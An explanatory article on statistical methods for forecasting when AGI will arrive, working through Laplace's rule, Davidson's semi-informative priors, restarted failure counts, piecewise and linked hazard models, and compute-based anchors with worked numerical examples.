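# Regime-switching, change-point and hierarchical Bayesian priors for forecasting when a technology arrives

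## Forecasting an arrival that has not happened yet

Regime-switching, change-point and hierarchical priors are statistical models for estimating when something will happen if the pace of progress towards it has changed. The event here is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Building such a system has been a central aim of AI research since the field took shape at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, but nobody has yet succeeded by that definition.

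A forecaster can estimate when a technology will arrive in two ways. The inside view starts from the details of how someone would build it, such as how much computation the training would take, which problems remain, and how far today's systems fall short. The outside view starts from similar past cases, such as how long ambitious research goals usually take. Davidson, who borrows the terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and whether AGI had arrived. The answer is meant only as a starting point, which forecasters can then adjust up or down using evidence about actual AI systems.

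### Hazard, survival and belief

The basic quantity is the hazard, the chance that the technology arrives in the next year given that it has not arrived yet. The survival probability, the chance that it still has not arrived by some later date, is the product of each year's chance of no arrival up to that date. If the hazard is 2% a year, the survival probability after a decade is 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so the chance of arrival within the decade is about 18%. Adding up the yearly hazards would give 20%, which is slightly too high because each year's 2% applies only if the technology has not already arrived.

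If a technology has not arrived after ten years, the chance that it arrives in the eleventh is still 2%. At the start, the chance that it would arrive in exactly the eleventh year was 1.6%, which is the 0.82 probability of no arrival in the first ten years multiplied by 2%. Nearly all the forecasts below are conditional on the technology not having arrived yet.

The hazard of AGI is unknown, so a Bayesian forecaster spreads belief over many possible values of it. The spread before seeing any evidence is the prior, and the spread afterwards is the posterior. The forecaster gets the posterior from Bayes' theorem, by multiplying the weight on each value by the probability that value gave to what actually happened, then rescaling so that the weights sum to one. For example, AGI did not arrive in the 64 years from 1957 to 2020. Before rescaling, a hazard of 10% a year therefore keeps about a thousandth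 of its original weight, a hazard of 1% keeps 53%, and a hazard of 0.1% keeps 94%. Years without AGI count heavily against high hazards and very little against low ones, which explains much of what follows.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The oldest method for setting such a prior comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and gave every value of that chance between 0 and 1 the same prior weight. After s successes in N trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(N + 2). This is the observed success rate with one extra success and one extra failure added to the count.

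For AGI, let a trial be a calendar year and start counting after 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance of no AGI through the end of 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Although that number may look reasonable, the rule that produced it also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which nobody at Dartmouth should have believed. The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

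Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about 1957, and that optimism carries over to its forecasts today. Under the rule, the record of failure is the only reason for doubt, but there was a second reason from the outset, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed quickly. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion piece, Davidson illustrated the flaw with a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule would suggest that it will probably stand for about another month, but buildings usually last much longer.

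### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Davidson's remedy was to keep Laplace's machinery and open up its settings, choosing them by common sense and by comparison with past technologies. The result is what Davidson calls a semi-informative prior. It has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, written 1/γ, is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
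- The number of virtual successes, α, sets how fast repeated failure lowers the estimated chance of success. A smaller α means faster. Laplace's value is 1.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence. The calculation above used 1956.
- The trial definition says what one unit of effort is. A calendar year is the simplest choice.

For the prior over p, the unknown chance of success per trial, Davidson uses a beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). One can read α and β as the successes and failures that the forecaster pretends to have seen beforehand. Now suppose n real trials fail. Each value of p gave that outcome a probability of (1−p)^n, and multiplying the density by this factor yields another beta distribution,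 with β + n in place of β. Its mean is the new chance of success on the next trial:

E(p) = α/(α + β + n) = 1/(γ + n/α), where γ = (α + β)/α.

Before any failures, this equals 1/γ. Once n/α is much larger than γ, the starting assumption hardly affects the result. Laplace's rule is the special case γ = 2, α = 1.

When α = 1, a forecast over several trials takes little more work. After n failures, the next trial fails with probability 1 − 1/(γ + n), which is (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n). If it does fail, the record stands at n + 1 failures, and the trial after that fails with probability (γ + n)/(γ + n + 1). Multiply m of these fractions together and each denominator cancels against the next numerator, so that only the first numerator and the last denominator remain:

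chance of no success in the next m trials = (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central choice for calendar-year trials was γ = 300. With n = 64 failures and m = 16 years to go, the formula gives a survival probability of 363/379, or 0.958, and hence the 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 that Davidson reports. With n = 0, the survival probability reaches one half when m = γ − 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that, as of 1956, AGI had a 50% chance of taking more than 299 years.

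The choice of trial length also stops being a problem if the forecaster first sets the probability of success over some period and then calculates γ from it. For example, a 10% chance over the first 20 years requires γ = 181 if trials are years and γ = 2,161 if they are months. Both versions then give a 5.3% chance over the first ten years.

Davidson based the 1/300 estimate on four classes of comparable cases, giving the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. A list of 11 successes in this class had a median completion time of 75 years, but it leaves out failures, so Davidson marked this down to a conservative estimate of 1/300, with 1/50 as the optimistic one. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a ceiling of about 1/130. Davidson reached another ceiling, 1/100, by considering how many of the other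 grand technologies now under development could plausibly succeed in a decade. Notable mathematical conjectures, which have the best data but the least obvious relevance, suggested about 1/170. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

The choice of first-trial probability matters more than any other. For calendar-year trials, 1/100 gives an 8.9% chance of arrival by 2036 and 1/1000 gives 1.5%. When the first-trial probability is low, past failures barely change the forecast. At 1/1000, the formula gives 1.6% for the first sixteen years of research and 1.5% for sixteen years starting after 64 failures. At 1/50, the figures are 25% and 12%. A very low forecast for 2036 therefore has to rest on an initial belief that the problem is extremely hard, or on evidence from outside the framework, rather than on decades of failed attempts.

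The number of virtual successes, α, has a smaller effect within the range Davidson thought sensible, 0.5 to 1. It expresses how sure the forecaster was in advance about the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, shows that a hundred failures lower an initial estimate of 1/100 to 1/200 if α = 1, but only to 1/110 if α = 10. With α = 0.1, just fifty failures would lower it from 1/100 to 1/600, which seems far too large a drop for a run of failures that was never very surprising.

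Davidson's overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. It is higher than 4.2% mainly because it also counts trials by growth in researchers and in computing power, both of which were rising fast. It averages several such priors and gives some weight to AGI being impossible. Davidson calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, because five of the sixteen years would have passed and there would be more failed trials. Davidson did not intend it as a final judgement, because the framework excludes all evidence about how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving.

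### One rate for every era

The formula keeps Laplace's assumption that every trial has the same chance of success, p. The estimate E(p) falls as failures accumulate because the forecaster learns that p was low all along, but p itself never changes. Epoch AI notes that this is hardest to accept if the count starts in antiquity, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The assumption then implies that a year in the ancient world had the same chance of producing AGI as a year today.

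Davidson lists the assumption among the framework's weaknesses and calls it unrealistic, but argues that relaxing it would not change much. One test split AGI into several independent parts, each with its own prior, so that early success became very unlikely and the yearly chance first rose and then slowly declined. With the chance of AGI within the first hundred years held fixed, the 4.2% became 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred. In a version where the steps had to come in order, the yearly chance was again within a factor of about two of the original after some fifty years. Davidson concluded that the answer depends on the inputs rather than the shape of the model, at least for someone who has no idea how many steps remain.

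I̶t is a reasonable argument, but it comes with an exception.

Davidson acknowledged that a framework could give a quite different answer if it treated arrival as unusually likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036, but thought this unreasonable for someone forecasting from deep ignorance. That seems right for the isolated observer of 1956, but a forecaster who has watched the field speed up has more evidence. A model with eras is the exception Davidson set aside, so the dispute is mostly about which evidence to use.

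Several families of models let it in, each in its own way:

- Late start-times drop the early failures and begin the count again at a more recent date.
- Piecewise hazards keep the whole record but give each era its own chance of success.
- Change-point models treat the date of the break as unknown and estimate it from data, such as a series on training compute.
- Markov-switching models add a yearly chance that the present era ends, so that a fast era need not last.
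- Discounting methods keep old failures as evidence at a fraction of their full weight.
- Hierarchical priors treat the rates of different eras or technologies as related, so that each one informs the estimates of the others.
- Growth-mode models read economic history as a short sequence of ever faster eras and ask when the next will begin.

### A running example

To compare them, suppose that AI research has had a slow era of 55 years, from 1957 to 2011, and a fast era of 15 years, from 2012 to 2026, and that neither produced AGI. The task is to forecast whether AGI will arrive in the ten years from 2027 through 2036. The 2012 boundary is illustrative, and the arithmetic applies Davidson's formula to inputs that Davidson did not use.

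With an undivided prior, the boundary has no effect, and the forecast uses n = 70 past failures and m = 10 future trials. With α = 1 and γ = 100, the probability of no AGI by the end of 2036 is 169/179, so the probability of AGI by then is 5.6%. With γ = 300, the probability of no AGI is 369/379, so the probability of AGI is 2.6%. Laplace's rule is included for comparison.

| Prior (α = 1) | Chance given to 1957 | Chance given to 2027 | AGI by end of 2036 | Median further wait |
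|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, γ = 2 | 50% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 71 years |
| γ = 100 | 1% | 0.59% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| γ = 300 | 0.33% | 0.27% | 2.6% | 369 years |

The 2.6% is lower than Davidson's 4.2% for the same γ almost entirely because the window is ten years instead of sixteen. The six extra failures since 2020 lower the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

None of these figures depends on the order of the failures. If the 15 fast years had come first and the 55 slow ones last, the field would now be moving slowly, but the undivided prior would still give 5.6% and 2.6%.

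## Restarting the count of failures at a later date

The simplest way to account for a new era is to stop counting the failures that came before it. In the semi-informative prior, this means changing the regime start-time and leaving the other three inputs as they were. Davidson defines the regime start-time as a date before which the failure to build AGI provides very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards.

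### How much the start-time matters

Davidson compared five dates. The default is 1956. By about 2000, computing power comparable to a human brain's had become affordable, by which Davidson means that $1 billion would buy machines capable of 10^15 operations a second. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and around 1650 philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The last date, 5000 BC, is for anyone who counts all human attempts to automate work. With calendar-year trials and α = 1, the chances of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, are:

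| Count starts in | Failures by 2020 | γ = 1000 | γ = 300 | γ = 100 | γ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | about 7,000 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 1650 | 370 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 1945 | 75 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 1956 | 64 | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 2000 | 20 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 failures from the count. At γ = 1000 this makes no visible difference, because those failures had barely changed the forecast. At γ = 50 it raises the forecast by half, and under Laplace's rule it raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. A later start therefore makes a large difference only when the prior was optimistic to begin with.

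Davidson points out that the 5000 BC row is misleading because it gives ancient years the same weight as modern ones. Giving them a small fraction of that weight, a form of discounting covered later, removes most of the effect.

### Why it matters more when the field is growing

The start-time has a larger effect when trials are defined by research effort. Davidson's preferred trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of these trials, and faster growth means more trials per year. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson assumed that the calendar-year forecast would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research between 1930 and 2014. AI has grown faster, and Davidson used 11% as a central figure and 16% at the high end.

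At 16%, AI research gets through about three and a half times as many trials a year as a field growing at 4.3%. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 226 ordinary years of failure, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 56 ordinary years of further attempts. With γ = 100, the formula from the previous section gives

56/(100 + 226 + 56 − 1) = 15%.

If the count starts in 2000, only about 71 of the 226 failures remain, and the forecast becomes 56/226, or 25%. These are Davidson's high-end figures. The central estimate, which combines 11% growth with a first-trial probability of 1/300, rises less, from 8% to 10%.

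Fast growth in research effort adds future attempts, which raise the forecast, but it also adds past failures, which lower it. With γ = 100, the prior gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving by 2020 if trials are calendar years, and about 70% if they are researcher-years growing at 16%. The absence of AGI is much more surprising in the second case, so it lowers the estimate more. A late start-time removes most of that correction but keeps all the extra future attempts. This combination favors a high forecast, and anyone who uses it should explain why effort before 2000 was so much less informative than the promise of effort after 2020 would suggest.

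For trials based on training compute, the starting point can be an amount of computation instead of a date. Davidson tried two such priors:

- The lifetime anchor gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. It counts from one dollar's worth of computing in 1956.
- The evolutionary anchor puts the even chance at 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. It counts only from 10^21 operations, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks of testing.

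The evolutionary anchor gives about a 17% chance of AGI by 2036, against 12% for the lifetime anchor, even though its first-trial probability is lower. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model with the largest training run as of 2020, used only about 300 times the compute at which the evolutionary count begins, so that prior is updated on few failures. The lifetime anchor had already given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2020, and its estimate fell sharply when AGI did not appear.

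A late start-time also weakens the case that AGI is impossible. In one test, Davidson put 20% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible and the rest on a researcher-year prior with 21% growth. By 2020 the weight on impossibility had risen to 33% if the count began in 1956, but only to 25% if it began in 2000. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 7.3% with the 1956 start and 12% with the 2000 start.

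Davidson did not include these increases in the main researcher-year estimates. Halving the number of virtual successes (α) to 0.5 makes each failure count for twice as much, which would lower the central estimate from 8% to 6% and the high-end one from 15% to 9%. Davidson considered this change about as plausible as a late start-time and treated the two as cancelling out. But adopting both raises the forecast, because a late start leaves few failures for the smaller α to magnify.

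### Whether there was a first trial

Choosing a start-time means assuming that the technology first had a real chance of arriving in some particular year, and that each later trial had the same underlying chance. Few inventions have a history like that. No workshop in ancient Greece could have produced an electric light bulb. In the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy could make a strip of metal glow with a current, but the materials were unreliable and electricity was expensive. Inventors then produced dozens of designs before Thomas Edison's bulb proved cheap and durable enough for mass production. The chance of success rose from zero to near certainty over most of a century, so choosing any one of those years as the first trial would be arbitrary.

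The lottery picture fits the last stage of the search for a light bulb reasonably well. Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, and each new fibre probably had about as good a chance as the last. But this was a short search, made when electric power, vacuum pumps and earlier bulbs already existed. The picture does not fit the decades before, and a prior for AGI has to cover the whole period.

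One of Davidson's three replies to this objection is to start the count later. Someone who thinks AI research had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years can start in 1966. Davidson concedes that this is only a partial solution, since the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966, and the need to finish earlier steps first could keep affecting it long afterwards. Starting later also makes little difference to the forecast. For calendar-year trials, dropping those ten failures raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 9.5% at γ = 100, and from 4.2% to 4.3% at γ = 300.

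Another reply is to use the models with several parts or steps from the previous section. The last reply is to drop the trials altogether. Each semi-informative prior implies a curve for the total effort that AGI will require, and a forecaster can judge that curve directly without accepting the process that generated it. Davidson argues that other reasonable curves would change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two, provided that they reflect the same views about initial difficulty, learning from failure and future growth in research, but acknowledges that the argument is not watertight.

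This last reply largely answers the complaint about a first trial. If α = 1, then γ − 1 is the median number of trials the forecaster expected at the outset, which makes sense even if nobody can identify the first trial. The reply is a weaker answer to the other half of the complaint, that the chance of success rises as the prerequisites are met. A later start-time can remove the early failures from the count, but it cannot raise the present hazard above the one the forecaster began with.

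### The most that restarting can do

This limit follows from the formula. With α = 1, the chance of success in the next m trials after n counted failures is

m/(γ + n + m − 1).

The number of failures, n, appears only in the denominator, so the forecast is highest when n = 0. It is then m/(γ + m − 1), the probability the prior gave to success in the first m trials. Changing α cannot raise the estimate for the next trial, 1/(γ + n/α), above 1/γ.

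In the running example, the full record has 70 failures, and a start-time at the beginning of 2012 keeps 15 of them. The chances of AGI in the ten years from 2027 through 2036 are:

| Failures counted | Laplace, γ = 2 | γ = 100 | γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 12.3% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| The fast era's 15 | 38.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| None | 90.9% | 9.2% | 3.2% |

Dropping every failure multiplies the forecast by 1 + n/(γ + m − 1), which is 1.64 at γ = 100 and 1.23 at γ = 300. If a forecaster starts from 1/300 and restarts the count in 2012 because they believe progress since then has been transformative, their forecast rises from 2.6% to 3.1%. No choice of start-time could raise it above 3.2%.

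Restarting is also hard to tell apart from having been more optimistic all along. Davidson notes that when α = 1, someone who began with γ = 10 and has seen ten failures holds the same beliefs as someone who began with γ = 20 and has seen none. Both give the next trial a 1/20 chance of success and will update in the same way afterwards. Similarly, a forecaster who restarts in 2012 with γ = 100 agrees with one who began in 1956 with γ = 45 and counted every failure since, because 45 + 55 = 100. Both arrive at 8.1%, and the restarted model doesn't represent faster progress any more than the other one does.

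Davidson's first-trial probabilities come mostly from how long ambitious projects take from their beginning, so reusing one in 2012 also, oddly, treats the field as if it were back at Dartmouth in 1956. This discards 55 years of accumulated knowledge along with 55 years of failure. Someone who thinks the field was much better placed in 2012 than in 1956 should give the fast era a higher first-trial probability, but the start-time doesn't help in choosing it. The probability would have to be about 1/26 to give a 20% chance of success in the next ten years after 15 fast-era failures.

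### Why failure cannot reveal a faster era

It might seem that the record itself could show whether the hazard changed in 2012. To see why it cannot, compare two models with γ = 100 and α = 1. In one, a single unknown hazard applies to all 70 years. In the other, each era has its own hazard, drawn independently from the same prior. The chance of no success in the first n trials is (γ − 1)/(γ + n − 1), so the two models gave these probabilities to what happened:

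one hazard throughout: 99/169 = 0.586

two eras with separate hazards: 99/154 × 99/114 = 0.643 × 0.868 = 0.558.

The ratio of these probabilities, 0.558/0.586 or about 0.95, is the Bayes factor for separate hazards. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. A forecaster who began by thinking the two models equally likely should now put 48.8% on separate hazards, slightly below the initial 50%.

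The two models give the same probabilities for the slow era, so the difference comes entirely from the fast one. Under a single hazard, 55 failures have already lowered the estimate to 1/155 by the start of 2012, and the chance of 15 more failures is 154/169, or 0.911. Under separate hazards, the estimate returns to 1/100 and the chance of 15 failures is 0.868. The model with separate hazards therefore gave a slightly higher probability of arrival in the years after 2012, when the technology did not arrive.

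The choice of prior and the position of the boundary change the size of the penalty but cannot reverse this result. A hazard low enough to make one long run of failures likely also makes the next run likely, so a model in which both eras share a hazard always gives an unbroken record of failure at least as much probability as a model in which each era draws its own hazard from the same prior. The Bayes factor is 0.99 at γ = 300, where the prior already made the failures likely, and 0.08 under Laplace's rule.

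The model with separate hazards gives a higher estimate for the next year in the fast era (1/115) than in the slow one (1/155), but only because the fast era is shorter and so has accumulated fewer failures. If 2012 had marked the start of a slump instead, the figures would be the same, and restarting the count would still have raised the ten-year forecast from 5.6% to 8.1%.

The same point is easier to see if we assume the hazards are known. If the yearly hazard had stayed at 1% after 2011, the chance of 15 years without AGI would have been 86%. If it had risen to 3%, the chance would have been 63%, and if it had risen to 10%, 21%. The absence of AGI is therefore strong evidence against a rise to 10% but only mild evidence against a rise to 3%. It favors a low hazard in both eras but is too weak to rule out a moderate rise in the second.

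A forecaster who thinks the hazard has risen must therefore find evidence elsewhere, for example in progress indicators such as training compute, and assume a link between the indicator and the chance of arrival. The choice of link can matter as much as the data. Davidson's researcher-year trial assumes that every 1% increase in total research effort has the same chance of producing AGI. A field growing at a steady rate then has a constant number of trials each year, and its estimated hazard falls slowly as they fail. Davidson also considered treating each researcher-year as one trial, however many had gone before. With the same growth in researchers, the estimated yearly chance of AGI then climbs steeply and stays high, even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson rejected that version as unreasonable, for reasons unrelated to the field's growth rate.

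## Giving each era its own hazard

Restarting the count discards everything before the chosen date. A piecewise-constant hazard model keeps the whole record and lets the hazard differ between eras. The model comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live.

### The piecewise-constant model

Cut the time line into intervals and let the hazard be constant within each one: λ₁ in the first, λ₂ in the second, and so on. The hazard is now a continuous rate instead of a yearly chance, but the two are nearly equal when small. A rate of 0.02 a year, for example, gives a 1.98% chance of arrival within the year. To get the survival probability, multiply each interval's hazard by the time spent in it, add the results to get the cumulative hazard H(t), and take

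S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

The running example has two intervals, so the probability of no AGI through 2026 is exp(−55λ₁ − 15λ₂).

Steps approximate a gradually changing hazard only crudely, but many short steps can follow it closely if there are enough data to estimate them. Friedman (1982), in *Piecewise Exponential Models for Survival Data with Covariates*, worked out how the estimates behave when the true hazard is not a step function and the intervals get shorter as the data grow.

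In a medical study, a patient who dies at time t contributes h(t) × S(t) to the likelihood, where h(t) is the hazard at that time. A patient still alive when the study ends is called censored and contributes only S(t). A forecast of AGI has a single subject, censored at the end of 2026, so the exponential above is the entire likelihood.

The usual prior for each hazard is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−bλ) and whose mean is α/b. Here α is again the number of virtual successes, and b is a number of virtual years of observation. If an interval then contains d real arrivals in T years, the posterior is another gamma distribution, with α + d in place of α and b + T in place of b. *Multiscale Bayesian Survival Analysis* (2020) uses this update for each interval separately. When nothing has arrived, α stays the same and only b grows. Averaging e^(−λt) over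 the posterior gives

chance of no arrival in the next t years = ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^α.

This is the semi-informative prior in continuous time. With α = 1 and b = γ − 1, it matches the earlier formula exactly, so γ = 100 corresponds to b = 99.

If each era's hazard has its own independent prior of this kind, the 55 slow years lower the estimate of λ₁ but do not affect the estimate of λ₂. The fast era has T = 15, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/(99 + 15 + 10), or 8.1%. Restarting the count in 2012 gave the same figure because the two procedures are the same. If another era begins in 2027, it has no data, and the forecast returns to the 9.2% that the prior gave to the first ten years of research.

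### Laplace's rule without trials

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, sought a prior that doesn't depend on trial length, as Laplace's rule does. They start from a prior on the rate λ that has the same form whether one measures time in days or centuries. Only a density proportional to 1/λ has this property, and it is the limit of a gamma distribution as α and b both go to zero. After S events in T years, this prior gives a (1 + t/T)^(−S) chance of no events in the next t years. For S = 0 the result is 100%, which is absurd, so Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual success. The chance of no event is then T/(T + t), which is the gamma formula with α = 1 and b = 0. Laplace's rule approaches the same expression as its trials get shorter.

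For the running example, the rule gives a 12.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if the forecaster counts all 70 years and 40% if they count only the fast era. Both figures are slightly higher than those from Laplace's rule with yearly trials, and this rule is just as over-optimistic about the first years of an era. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using it when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

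### Priors that tie the eras together

With independent priors, data from the slow era don't inform the hazard in the fast one. That seems wrong, since people are working on the same problem in both. Survival analysts often link the hazards of neighbouring intervals instead. One way is a chain of gamma distributions, in which each interval's expected hazard equals the hazard of the interval before. Another is a random walk, in which each log hazard is the previous one plus a random step that is equally likely to be up or down. The dependent gamma process in *Bayesian Nonparametric Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2020) has a setting for the strength of the link, and setting it to zero makes the intervals independent. The package *causalBETA* (2023) uses a process similar to the random walk, in which the correlation between two intervals fades with the distance between them. An interval with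 no data then gets a hazard similar to those of recent intervals.

Lázaro, Armero and Alvares (2024), in *Bayesian regularization for flexible baseline hazard functions in Cox survival models*, compared several of these priors on the lifespans of 250 nematode worms that had fed on Salmonella bacteria. They divided about three and a half weeks into as many as 40 intervals. The random-walk prior gave the best fit among the piecewise models, smoothed the estimated hazard and narrowed its uncertainty. In their simulations, too, the choice of prior strongly affected the estimated hazard. Yet the worm data were rich by the standards of technology forecasting, since the researchers had recorded the deaths of all but five worms.

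When no interval contains an event, the forecast depends mostly on how the prior ties the eras' hazards together. In one example, γ = 100 and the random walk has a single step in 2012, when the hazard either tripled or fell to a third of its old value, with equal prior probability. Fifteen years without AGI are less likely if the hazard tripled, so the probability that it tripled falls from 50% to 44%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 13.1% if the hazard tripled and 2.1% if it fell, which gives a weighted average of 7.0%.

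That is higher than the 5.6% from a single hazard, even though the hazard was as likely to fall as to rise. Tripling a hazard adds more than cutting it to a third takes away, so the expected hazard rises with each step of a random walk on the log hazard. A chain of gamma distributions keeps the expected hazard constant. We can imitate one here by giving the tripling a prior chance of 1/4 and the fall 3/4, which makes the average multiplier exactly 1 and the forecast 4.4%. Statisticians choose between these priors for smoothness, and when there are many deaths in the data, the choice may hardly matter to the survival curve. Here it changes the forecast by more than half, although neither prior contains any information that AI progress sped up.

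Medical statisticians face a milder form of this problem. Hardcastle, Livingstone and Baio (2025), in *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo*, report that since 2018, 56% of the cancer-drug appraisals by England's health-technology regulator, NICE, have relied on studies that ended before most of the deaths. With a plain random walk, uncertainty about the log hazard keeps growing after the data stop. They therefore add a drift, which pulls the hazard towards a range that experts find plausible or makes it follow a known curve, such as the rise of mortality with age in the general population. They argue that when data are this sparse, an informative prior is the only way to forecast sensibly. About 90% of the observations in one of their example datasets are censored, whereas for AGI all of them are, and there is no general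 population to supply a curve.

*Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models* (2024) argues that the earlier intervals of a piecewise model also inform the forecast if the model carries some quantity, such as a treatment effect, across the break. The paper is responding to a common criticism that only the last interval informs the forecast. In technology forecasting, the natural quantity to carry across is the chance of success per unit of effort.

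### Letting inputs set the hazard

Davidson's researcher-year trials give each era its own hazard, although Davidson does not describe them as a piecewise hazard. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and the hazard in any year is that chance multiplied by the year's number of trials. The forecaster estimates the chance from the whole record and uses data on research effort to determine how the hazard changes from year to year.

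Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years because of a model by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, the level of technology A improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers times A^φ, where φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new research. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, because during the twentieth century research workforces grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly constant percentage rate. A is then proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years so far, so each 1% increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage. If every 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, then the chance is also the same for every 1% increase in R. The yearly hazard is therefore proportional to the growth rate of R, and it triples if R starts growing three times as fast.

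However, the forecast rises much less than the growth rate does. With a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2% if research grows at 3% a year, 7.9% at 11% and 11% at 21%, so growth seven times as fast multiplies the forecast by about three and a half. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the same increase in growth raises the forecast only from 11% to 17%, because past failures lower an optimistic estimate more.

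The results also depend on what counts as ordinary growth. Raising it from 4.3% a year to 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, lowers Davidson's central estimate from 8% to 5.1%. Davidson also acknowledges that the model counts new researchers as extra effort but not as evidence of progress, even though they may be joining the field because earlier research went well.

### Counting compute instead of researchers

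Davidson's compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. One method for setting the first-trial probability converts research into compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Efficiency thus doubled about 5.5 times while total researcher-years doubled about once, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

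The other methods use biology. Besides the lifetime and evolutionary anchors, Davidson tried a log-uniform model. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between the evolutionary anchor's starting point, 10^21 operations, and its estimate for evolution, 10^41. Each tenfold increase in compute within that range therefore starts with a 4% chance of being the one that produces AGI. As compute grows without success, the remaining probability is spread over fewer increases, so the chance that the next one succeeds rises, whereas under a semi-informative prior it falls.

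Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and tried two levels of spending on the largest training run:

| Compute model | AGI by 2036 if top spending reaches $100 million | If it reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from research | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
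| Average | 11% | 20% |

Weighting the two columns equally gives the central estimate of 15%. This is nearly double the researcher-year figure, partly because half of the models in the table have a late start-time. Davidson lowered the 15% to 13% after allowing for fewer virtual successes, and used $1 billion of spending in the final estimate.

The $100 million assumption was cautious even in 2020. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train, and spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, the cost would have passed $100 million by about 2023. In an early 2026 article on AGI timelines, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours considered what might come next in 2032 and mentioned single models costing $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. The smaller sum is ten times Davidson's aggressive figure for 2036.

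A present-day forecast that assumes higher spending also has to count the failed trials that past spending has paid for, so it can't simply use the figure in the right-hand column. If compute follows the $100 billion path and half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, has happened by 2026 without producing AGI, the log-uniform model gives about 17% for the rest of the path, down from 29% in 2020. The probability falls because only half of the growth remains, even though each further step of growth is now more likely to produce AGI.

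### How far a faster era can raise the forecast

In the running example, let each slow year count as one trial and each fast year as w trials. By the end of 2026 there have been 55 + 15w failures, and the next ten years bring another 10w attempts. With α = 1, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

10w/(γ − 1 + 55 + 25w).

Davidson's method gives a w of about 3.3 for a field growing at 15% a year instead of 4.3%. The larger values show what happens if the speed-up was greater.

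| Trials per fast year | Failures by end of 2026 | Chance per trial in 2027 (γ = 100) | AGI by end of 2036, γ = 100 | AGI by end of 2036, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 3.3 | 104.5 | 0.49% | 14% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 205 | 0.33% | 25% | 17% |
| 100 | 1,555 | 0.06% | 38% | 35% |

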